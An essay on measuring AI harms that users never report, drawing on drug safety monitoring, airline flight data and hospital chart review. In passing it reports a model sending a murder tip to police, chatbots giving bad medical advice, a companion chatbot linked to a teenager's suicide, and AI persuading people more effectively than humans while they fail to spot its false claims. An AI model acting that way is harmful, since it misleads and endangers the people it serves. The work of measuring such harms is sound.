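Open models may have no central log to search, since each user decides whether to keep a record. A business that uses an open model to screen job applicants could keep good records if it wanted to or had to, but a fraudster using the same model would have a strong reason to delete them.

Logs are well suited to finding harms that an agent does directly, such as breaking into a server or deleting a file, because the transcript contains the harmful act. Even a complete log may not include the consequences, though. Anthropic's log showed that a model had sent the murder tip, but the police department's records were needed to show that nobody had acted on it.

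Harm from chatbots that give advice is harder to detect. Suppose a man describes chest pain to a chatbot, and it tells him that he probably has indigestion. He ends the conversation and dies that night. A search of the logs might flag the conversation for bad advice, along with thousands of others in which the user did have indigestion or saw a doctor anyway. The logs would not show that he died, and his death certificate is unlikely to mention a chatbot.

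## The case for measuring whole populations

Nobody can tell from a chat log whether the man with chest pain would have called an ambulance if he had never opened the chatbot, or would have decided for himself that it was indigestion and died anyway. Some researchers therefore think that harms like this have to be measured in groups. If people who consult a chatbot die of untreated heart attacks more often than similar people who do not, the difference is the chatbot's average counterfactual contribution, meaning how much worse things turned out than they would have without it. Because this method compares death rates, it doesn't need to identify any of the victims.

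Other harms build up slowly and never form a single event. Jiao, Chen and colleagues analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). One involved a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot for several months. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to cross a safety threshold, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the danger. His case is on record because he died, but no database would include another child who spent the same months talking to a chatbot and ended up sleeping badly and seeing less of their friends.

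### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Drug regulators have long dealt with both kinds of harm. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in late 1957 as a sleeping pill, and its makers also promoted it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it caused severe birth defects in over 10,000 children by 1962. Many babies had no arms, and their hands grew straight from their shoulders. This had been so rare that doctors who saw several cases knew something was wrong. Even so, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, people considered genetics, pollution and nuclear tests before the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the defects to thalidomide in November 1961, almost four years after the drug went on sale.

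Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people with arthritis. In an invented example, a doctor with 100 such patients might expect two heart attacks a year and see three, with nothing to show that the drug caused the extra one.

The first clear sign of danger came from a clinical trial that reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. About 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on naproxen, an older painkiller. The difference was at first taken to mean that naproxen protected the heart. A trial against a placebo later confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

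Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, worked out when routine monitoring could have caught the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. The World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports received its first report of a heart attack blamed on the drug in late 2003. The reports did not cross the usual alert threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. About 93 per cent of the 2,422 reports eventually received were of heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only once the risk was public. Medical records covering 30 million Europeans showed a strong association in the third quarter of 2000.

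Voluntary reports gave some sign of the harm, but did not come close to showing its scale. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* notes that the FDA had prepared two reports on notifications of possible heart problems by February 2001. Estimating the scale took a study of Californian patients, which David Graham, of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* appears to summarise the same study, with 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease. The odds of such a case were 59 per cent higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high at doses above 25 mg a day. Graham estimated that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases in the United States, although nobody could tell which patients'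 cases those were. About 44 per cent of serious coronary heart disease cases were fatal nationally, which would mean roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

The estimated size of a drug's risk depends on the comparison used. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) studied 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. When the researchers compared these patients with similar rofecoxib users, current users had an 18 per cent higher risk than past users. When they compared each patient's last three months with the same patient's earlier record, the increase was 83 per cent. Both methods would have detected the risk within three years of the drug's launch.

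### Help for attackers

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack will not report that it helped, and a failed attempt may leave no trace. Attacks are also far too rare to compare attack rates. Researchers can instead test whether AI makes ordinary people better at the skills an attacker would need.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (the filters that screen for dangerous requests)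 switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and got further on 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

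So few people finished that the trial's main comparison had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, according to Hong and colleagues. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Results also differ between laboratory and computer tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices outperform people who had only the internet, and even some experts, on biology tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group. Part of the gap between the laboratory and computer results may come from skills that are hard to convey in text, since both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

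The laboratory trial assigned participants at random, so its groups should differ only by chance, apart from their access to AI. The trial can therefore estimate the effect of that access under its own conditions. It cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also banned participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and an attacker would face neither restriction. With the classifiers off, the models withheld less information than the versions most people use.

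Inferring the risk of real attacks from the trial requires judgement. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

### Persuasion

Manipulation is even harder to find through reports, because the victim has to notice it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement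 again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

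AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI system's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

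People who have been persuaded rarely report it because the new opinion feels like their own. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. At least half of the AI system's converts might therefore have changed their minds if they had talked to a person instead, but neither they nor anyone reading the transcripts could tell which ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false statements. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". A survey asking people whether a chatbot had manipulated them would have the same weakness.

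The experiments measure a power that somebody could misuse, but a change of opinion is not in itself a harm, and a donation to Save the Children is presumably a benefit. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI system's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points could still matter if millions of people had such conversations, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations increase it.

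### Errors that nobody notices

A program that writes up medical consultations may record the wrong dose. If the doctor signs the note in a hurry and the patient never reads it, neither will report the error, so the hospital needs to check notes that nobody has complained about.

Suppose a hospital's software writes 200,000 notes a year. An auditor picks 500 at random and asks clinicians to compare each with a recording of the consultation. The clinicians find serious errors in 15, or 3 per cent. The best estimate for the year, allowing for sampling error, is about 6,000 notes with serious errors, even if the hospital has received only two complaints. The sample must be random, because an auditor who checked only the notes that somebody had queried would get a very different rate.

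A fixed test is easier to run but does not provide this rate. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true. It was right about 80 per cent of the time. Since guessing would be right half the time, they converted this to (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. ChatGPT also sometimes answered the same question "true" five times and "false" five times. The 20 per cent error rate cannot be applied to ChatGPT's answers to the public, because the researchers chose the claims and most people do not ask it true-or-false questions.

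The laboratory trial shows how errors can stay hidden. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The two groups requested the right materials about equally often. The organisers could spot the errors because they knew the correct answers. A novice working alone would have had only a failed experiment with several possible explanations.

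Even a good audit counts errors rather than harms, since a doctor may spot a wrong dose before anyone takes it. Measuring the consequences requires comparing outcomes. *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a trial by Oxford researchers in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios and decided what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Those using chatbots chose no better than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement. The trial measured only the net effect, so the chatbots may have helped some people and misled a similar number.

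### Old models and artificial tasks

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can complete trials of them. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the experiment, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). By the end of 2026, the leading companies had long since surpassed the models the trial tested.

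The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would add little. This schedule depends on the company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. It would not work for an open model, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

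Developers can get an answer sooner by making the test less realistic. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of a model the company had not yet released. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

The persuasion experiments are artificial in a different way, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Outside a survey, few people would give a stranger's arguments 14 minutes of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this, and add that a £1 donation is weak evidence about larger decisions such as how to vote.

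Defenders of trials can reply that the alternative is often expert opinion, which was inaccurate in the biology trial. Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6 and 5.2 per cent did. An artificial test that corrects an error of that size is useful, although it doesn't show how a better-equipped attacker would fare.

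### Small effects and missing comparison groups

Detecting small effects takes large trials. Suppose 1 per cent of people would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and a product raises that by 18 per cent, to 1.18 per cent. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would need about 52,000 people in each group, and few AI trials are close to that size.

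For drugs, medical databases solve much of this problem because they already cover millions of people and record who took what. The European records linked each heart attack to a prescription, but a patient's file does not normally mention that they asked a chatbot about their symptoms. Linking chatbot accounts to health records would fill the gap, but it would seriously intrude on privacy.

Institutions that control access to an AI tool can measure its effects more easily by introducing it at random. The University of Maryland did this in autumn 2025 with a study assistant built into its course website. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that access was associated with lower final grades. This is a typical harm without a specific event, since no student could identify when the assistant lowered their marks. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian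 article on the study, gives the difference as 4.12 points out of 100 among 1,353 students taking the same courses. Across all 2,379 students, it was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

The result calls for caution, because under 15 per cent of the students with access used the assistant. If it affected only those students, they must have lost an average of 20 to 28 points each, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the assistant's availability changed how instructors taught, or students without access happened to get better instructors. The university randomised only 30 instructors, so the study is much smaller than its number of students suggests.

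Students could also use ChatGPT or Gemini whether or not the university gave them its assistant. As AI spreads, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that doesn't use it, and any use in that group makes the measured effect smaller. If 60 per cent of the comparison group use AI as much as the test group does and the rest don't use it, the trial will show only 40 per cent of the true effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the internet group's devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI tools occasionally. No university could block its students' access that way for a whole term.

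Researchers can work around this by comparing heavy users with light ones, or the same people before and after a change, much as the British study compared patients with their own earlier records. They can also compare one AI system with another, as Reflection's trial did by using a rival model, Kimi K3, in place of a group without AI. That is a sensible way to judge whether a new model adds to the danger, but it misses any harm that both models cause equally. If the trial of 2000 had tested rofecoxib against a painkiller that was just as bad for the heart, it would have found no difference.

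## How much pilots' reports miss: evidence from recorders, observers and surveys

The disagreement over how to count AI harms is partly about how many go unreported, which nobody has measured directly. In aviation, that share has been measured for some less serious events, such as approaches flown too fast or landings too far down the runway. Airliners record their flights even when nothing goes wrong, so an airline can compare its pilots' reports with what the aircraft did.

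### How flight data monitoring works

Several large European airlines began analysing routine flight data in the 1970s, according to *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a good-practice guide from EOFDM, a forum of European operators. International standards now require this analysis for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes.

Suppose a crew comes in to land too fast. A quick access recorder stores the aircraft's speed, height, engine power and control movements throughout the flight. After landing, the airline copies the data, and its software compares them with limits the airline has set. One limit might be 15 knots above the target speed at a height of 500 feet. The software flags the approach as an event and gives it a severity score.

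An analyst then checks whether the event was real, since a faulty sensor or a sudden gust could have produced the same reading. If it was real, the airline may want to ask the crew about it. Airlines often leave this to a trusted intermediary, typically a pilot whom the union accepts, who can look up the crew's names, which the analyst never sees. The intermediary talks to the crew and passes on their explanation without identifying them.

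The conversation is necessary because, according to EOFDM, flight data show at best what happened, not why. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, data from one of them may not be enough to show what happened.

### One airline's reports compared with its recorders

*Accidents*, a Cranfield University study by Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, used data from a major European airline from June 2019 to May 2021. The airline's software flagged 3,702 events in 123,140 flights, about three per 100 flights. Pilots had filed safety reports on 398 of those events, or 10.75 per cent.

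The airline sorted the events by the kind of accident they could lead to, and the share with a report varied enormously.

| Possible accident | Flagged events | Events with a pilot's report | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| Flying into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Runway excursion (running off the runway) | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |

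The airline's pilots reported 93 precursors of mid-air collisions and 101 of runway excursions. The recorders show 13 times as many precursors of runway excursions as of mid-air collisions.

The figure for mid-air collisions is high partly because pilots must report every instruction from the system on airliners that tells them to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Before the pandemic, these instructions made up 49 per cent of the mid-air events, or about 63 of 128, and pilots reported 71 of the 128. If they filed every compulsory report, they reported only about 8 of the other 65 events, which were deviations from the correct altitude. That would be 12 per cent, much closer to the figures for terrain and loss of control. This is only an inference, because Nichanian and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two kinds of event.

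Runway excursion events had the lowest reporting share and the highest average severity. Nichanian and colleagues point out that they happen during take-off and landing, when pilots are busiest, and that the cockpit gives fewer warnings of them than of approaching terrain, so the crew may not realise that they have done anything unusual. Pilots may also keep quiet about their own mistakes. An earlier study that the paper cites found them more willing to report problems with weather, procedures or equipment than individual errors. The Cranfield data cannot separate these two explanations. The difference matters because legal protection for reporters cannot bring in reports of events that pilots never noticed.

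The share of events that pilots reported did not rise steadily with severity. Pilots reported 13.6 per cent of events that scored below 25 for severity, 5.6 per cent of those that scored 25 to 49, 11.2 per cent of those that scored 50 to 74, and 19.9 per cent of those that scored 75 and above. The relatively high share below 25 comes largely from the mid-air events, which have fairly low scores and a high reporting share.

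The scores are also only a rough guide to danger, because the airline uses a different formula for each type of event. A warning to pull up away from terrain automatically scores 100, while an overspeed scores more the further the aircraft exceeds the limit. A score of 60 for one type of event may not be as bad as 60 for another, and pilots do not see the score when they decide whether to write a report. Even so, they filed no report on 435 of the 543 events in the top band.

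Long-haul crews reported 15.9 per cent of their 674 events, and short-haul crews reported 9.6 per cent of their 3,028. The paper calls this difference not significant, which looks like a mistake, because a gap that large would almost never arise by chance with this many events. A different mix of events on long flights could explain the difference.

Reporting habits also changed during the study, so the undercount does not cancel out of the trend. Pilots reported 13 per cent of loss-of-control events before the pandemic and 36 per cent in the last of the study's three stages. Between the first stage and the last, flagged loss-of-control events fell by 90 per cent, from 576 to 58, while reports of them fell by 72 per cent, from 76 to 21. The last-stage numbers are small, but the reports clearly understate the decline.

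The study covers one airline in an abnormal period. It also starts from the flagged events, so it leaves out anything that pilots reported and the software missed. Pilots reported 10.75 per cent of the events the recorders caught, but the share they reported of all dangerous events could be higher or lower.

### Flags that do not mean danger

An algorithm flagged these events in the data, and some of the 3,304 that went unreported were probably not worth reporting. Bad weather, for example, can push an aircraft past a limit even when the crew is flying it well.

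Counts of terrain warnings can greatly overstate the number of real dangers. FlightGlobal reported that the British regulator thought false terrain alarms were seven times as common as genuine ones. On that estimate, only one alarm in eight was genuine. Bateman (2008), in *Indispensable Upgrades*, disputes that this is inherent in the technology. He was the Honeywell engineer who led the development of the most widely used warning system, so he had an interest in defending it, but he gives two specific causes. Many airlines had never updated the system's database of terrain and runways, and more than half of the large jets that carried the system did not feed it a direct GPS position. With both problems fixed, he wrote, crews got fewer than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights.

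Bateman also criticised an official study that used airlines' flight data to investigate unwanted alerts. He thought the main causes were the make of the warning unit and its software version, but the recorders were not set up to store either, so nobody could recover them afterwards.

Even if many of the 3,702 flagged events in the Cranfield study were trivial, pilots' reports would still have missed most of the important ones. If half were trivial, and pilots reported none of those, they would have reported only 21.5 per cent of the rest. Nearly four in five would have to be trivial for the reports to cover half of the important events.

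### Warnings close to the runway

Honeywell's warning system, EGPWS, compares an aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. If the aircraft gets too low, a voice in the cockpit warns the pilots. The unit also stores the flight path from 20 seconds before each alert until 10 seconds after it. Bateman explains that the recording has no date, time or aircraft registration, under agreements that the first airlines to install the system and their pilots' associations reached in 1995. Honeywell collects the data when units come in for repair or upgrade, and airlines can also send in their own.

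*CFIT Events* (Ishihara, 2019), a presentation by another Honeywell engineer, gives an example. A crew approaching a runway did not tune in to the radio beam that guides aircraft down to it, possibly because the beam was out of service. They descended below the minimum altitude for the approach and got two warnings, first that they were too low and then to pull up. At its lowest the aircraft was 153 feet above the ground, 1.5 nautical miles from the runway. On a normal three-degree descent it would have been about 480 feet above the runway at that distance. The date and the exact procedure the crew was flying are unknown.

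Honeywell found 224 such premature descents in nearly 24.4 million flights between 2000 and 2015, or about one in 109,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced in 50SKYSHADES's *Hazardous Airliner Landings Are Rare, Data Show, but Pilot Reporting Lags*. None ended in a crash. Nearly all were on approaches without the sophisticated ground-based guidance that major airports have. A Honeywell summary quoted in the article described the incidents as "mostly unreported by pilots or [air-traffic] controllers". Honeywell had previously kept the data private, partly to avoid antagonising pilots' unions.

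An earlier count was lower. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Nothing to Reinvent* that Honeywell had found 176 premature descents in approximately 24 million departures by late 2014. The later count includes 48 more events but only some 400,000 more flights. The rate in those added flights would be about 16 times the earlier rate, so Honeywell probably changed what it counted as a premature descent.

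The claim that most went unreported is hard to check. The Cranfield researchers could match recordings to pilots' reports, but nobody can do that reliably here without a date or a registration. The location in each recording would narrow the search, but the article gives neither a figure for "mostly" nor a method. The claim is consistent with Bateman's own account in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) Helped Lower the Flying Risk for Commercial Transport Aircraft?* (2015). He says that most alerts so near the runway go unreported, and that many pilots hesitate to report a close call with terrain unless a controller, a passenger or their airline has raised it. The president of the international pilots' federation told the *Journal* that punitive or apathetic responses from airlines and regulators did not help. It is reasonable to believe that most of the 224 went unreported, but this is the judgement of well-placed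 engineers, not a measurement.

The figure of 224 is also incomplete, because the unit stores data only when it gives an alert. In 2006 an aircraft with the system struck power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway. The unit gave no warning because its software was out of date and it had no direct GPS feed. If the aircraft had passed just above the lines, the unit would have stored no record of it, and perhaps no one on board would have noticed how close it came.

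### What crews regard as normal

People also don't report what they have got used to. In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines jet crashed on its approach to runway 18R at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. It had turned onto the final approach late, so the crew had to catch up with the descent path from far above. Rosenkrans quotes an official from the French aviation authority, who said Dutch investigators found that half of the approaches to that runway before the crash had involved a similarly late turn. The official said that nobody had complained to the controllers for months.

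An observer in the cockpit can notice such habits. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer rides on ordinary scheduled flights and records the hazards the crew meet, the mistakes they make, and how they deal with both. The airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees, and receives the results without names. These audits have recorded mistakes that the crew did not notice and so could not have reported.

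Observers don't rely on preset limits, so they can notice bad habits that no software looks for. But crews may fly more carefully when someone is watching, and an audit covers few flights. At the rates above, an audit of 500 flights would include about 15 events of the kind the Cranfield airline flagged, and would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of including a premature descent like those in Honeywell's data.

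### NASA's survey of pilots

In 1997 NASA began the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a project to measure safety events by interviewing a random sample of the people who witness them. NASA already ran a confidential reporting system for pilots, but the number of voluntary reports can jump after an accident. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, mentions a spike in reports of wrong-runway use in 2006, after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky.

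Interviewers phoned pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, to measure their exposure. They then asked how many times the pilot had experienced each of a long list of events, such as bird strikes, engine failures and severe turbulence. The designers ran experiments on how pilots remember events, arranged the questions accordingly, and tested the questionnaire on 600 pilots. The main survey ran from 2001 to the end of 2004. NASA had planned to add mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers, and then to hand the survey to an organisation that would run it permanently, but it did neither.

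In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that NASA was withholding the results of an $8.5 million interview survey of about 24,000 pilots, which had a response rate of 80 per cent (CBS News, *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*). According to one unnamed person familiar with the survey, bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway incursions (in which something is on a runway that should be clear) were at least twice as common in the pilots' answers as in official records.

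The news agency had been requesting the data under freedom of information law for 14 months. A senior NASA official refused, writing that releasing the data could harm public confidence in the airlines and their commercial welfare. NASA also told its contractor to return the data and delete them from its computers. The Federal Aviation Administration had already questioned the method, but the refusal made the results look both alarming and correct. Two reviews published in 2009 explain the problems with the method.

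GAO found that NASA had planned and designed the survey according to accepted principles, and called it "a successful proof of concept". The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), by a committee of aviation and survey experts, recommended that nobody use the public data to work out rates or trends of safety events.

GAO mainly assessed whether a survey like this could work, comparing the project's documents and methods with good practice. The National Research Council also analysed the answers, but only in the redacted version that NASA had made public. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero event counts were implausibly large. A few such answers can ruin an estimate for rare events. If 1,000 pilots had 10 near collisions between them, and an interviewer typed 30 instead of 3 for one pilot, the total would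 rise to 37.

Some questions also asked for things pilots could not know. A pilot who sees signs of an engine failure will report one, but an inspection may find that the engine was sound and another component had failed. The National Research Council says that NASA's team compared its engine-failure figures with those of the aviation regulator, which used a narrower definition, and inferred that the regulator was undercounting. Other questions used terms such as "hard landing", and even the pilots on the council's committee could not agree on what that meant.

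The questionnaire asked about "commercial" flying, which can include much more than the airlines, and some pilots in the sample flew only business jets. Small charter and air taxi operators had a fatal accident rate more than 33 times that of the scheduled airlines, so the mix of pilots could strongly affect the results. The survey did not record which aircraft each event involved.

Another problem GAO raised is that several pilots may witness the same event. An airliner has at least two pilots, so if every pilot in the country answered correctly, 100 bird strikes on airliners would produce at least 200 reports. This does not distort a rate per flight, because each flight also counts twice, but an analyst who wanted the total number of bird strikes would have to halve the figure. It is unclear from the press account whether "at least twice" allowed for this. Without the correction, the survey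 total could be double the official count even if the official count were complete.

The survey therefore gives little support for a factor of two, but it does not show that the official counts were complete either. The two reviews are easier to reconcile than their verdicts suggest. GAO also said that the survey needed revision before anyone could restart it, and that nobody had fully analysed the data or checked them against other sources. Some airlines were already monitoring flight data at the time, so comparing pilots' answers with the recordings for a few kinds of event could have shown how accurate their memories were.

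### Limits that somebody has to set first

The recorders in these studies found many events that people had not reported, but only events of a kind that somebody had already defined. In 2011, French officials began research on bad approaches. They compared 13 accidents and serious incidents from a 35-year period with the existing rules, and used those rules and the published approach procedures to define a "noncompliant" approach in terms that software could check. For example, the aircraft might turn onto the final course at too sharp an angle, or cross the final approach point at more than 180 knots. Software then searched the traffic records at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport for approaches that fitted the definition and, Rosenkrans reports, found 4,000 a month over two years.

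Companies that search AI logs are in the same position. Anthropic could scan its transcripts for signs of internet access because its staff already knew what earlier break-ins had in common. It is much harder to write a trigger for a companion chatbot that gradually draws a child away from their friends. Companies could also copy the cockpit observers by having people read randomly chosen conversations from start to finish. That could uncover common problems that nobody had thought to define, but it would be a poor way to find rare ones.

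The Cranfield figure of one event in nine is not a reliable estimate for AI, since the share reported ranged from 4 to 54 per cent within a single airline. But pilots are trained professionals with a reporting form, some protection from punishment and, for certain events, a duty to report. People who use chatbots have none of these, and many do not know when something has gone wrong, so they probably report a smaller share of the harms they suffer.

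A survey of chatbot users would have the same problem NASA had with engine failures. Users can report whether a chatbot told them to stop taking a medicine, but usually not whether the advice was wrong or caused the illness that followed.

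## How much hospital staff reports miss: evidence from record review

A hospital patient who becomes confused on her third day may be reacting to a new drug, or to the infection that brought her in. Her nurse deals with the confusion either way and may never think to report it. Harm is far more common in hospitals than bad approaches are in aviation, and much of it looks like illness. But hospitals keep a chart on every patient, so researchers can search the charts for harm and check how much of it the staff reported.

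### How the Global Trigger Tool works

Reading every page of every chart is slow. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation, therefore developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003, which uses a list of triggers to direct reviewers to the pages most likely to matter. A review goes like this:

1. The hospital draws a random sample of charts from patients who have already left. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, gives IHI's recommendation as 20 charts a month.
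2. Two or three trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look through each chart for triggers, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further to see whether medical care harmed the patient.
4. A doctor examines their findings and signs them off.
5. Each harm gets a severity grade, from E (temporary harm that needed treatment) to I (death).
6. The hospital divides the number of harms by its exposure, usually patient-days or admissions.

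Suppose a man receives morphine after a hip operation, and a nurse later gives him naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Naloxone is on the list of triggers, so the reviewer checks the nursing notes, finds that the man's breathing had slowed dangerously, and records a harm. If the notes showed instead that he had taken an overdose at home, the trigger would have been a false alarm.

The naloxone order records that somebody treated the harm. The nurse who gave the drug had to write it down, even if she didn't file a report or think that anything had gone wrong. An order to stop a medicine works as a trigger in the same way. Other triggers are test results, such as a rising creatinine level, which is a sign that the kidneys are failing.

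The choice of denominator in the last step can reverse a comparison between hospitals. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a 2026 study, applied the tool to 3,354 discharges from three hospitals. Hospital C had the highest rate of the three per 1,000 patient-days, with 103 harms compared with 58 at Hospital A, but the lowest per 100 admissions, with 48 compared with 52 at Hospital A.

When harm is common, a hospital can measure it by reviewing a small sample of charts each month, if it does so for long enough. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 charts a month at a Swedish hospital for four years. If a third of patients suffer some harm, a single month's 20 charts could easily show a rate anywhere from 13 to 54 per cent, but all 960 charts together narrow the margin to about 3 percentage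 points either way.

### Three methods on the same charts

The best-known test of the tool is *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011). The study used 795 randomly chosen charts of adults who had stayed in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. It compared the tool with staff reports and with the Patient Safety Indicators, a government method that searches the diagnosis codes hospitals assign at discharge. Harm meant any unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that led to death.

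| Method | Harms found | Deaths among them | Share of harmed patients found at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 4 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 4 | 5.8% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All three together | 393 | 8 | |

Staff reported 1 per cent of the 393 harms that Classen and colleagues say the three methods found between them. This is not the share of all harms that staff reported, because the total leaves out anything that all three methods missed. Sharek describes the 393 as the number that expert chart review had detected, which encourages readers to mistake it for a count of all harms.

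The total is also odd. The three methods' counts add up to exactly 393, and they match the total at every grade of severity too. If two methods had found the same harm, the counts would add up to more than the total. Either no harm was found twice, or Classen and colleagues credited each one to a single method. They do not explain which. If no harm was found twice, reviewers using the tool missed half of the deaths and every harm that staff reported. That is hard to believe, because the tool did so well in the study's other test.

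That other test, in the last column, is better evidence. At one of the three hospitals, a separate team led by doctors reviewed the complete records of every sampled patient, including their medical history outside the stay. Measured against this review, the tool found 94.9 per cent of the harmed patients and flagged no unharmed patients. Staff reports found none of the harmed patients. The figures count patients, not harms, so a patient with three injuries counts as found if the tool detects only one of them. The tool may find a smaller share of individual harms.

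Classen and colleagues also had an interest in the result. IHI paid for part of the study, all the authors had ties to IHI, and one had helped develop the tool. Other research finds that staff reports capture a slightly larger share of harms. Sharek puts the share at 2 to 8 per cent. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues that found about 4 per cent, relative to what trigger searches find.

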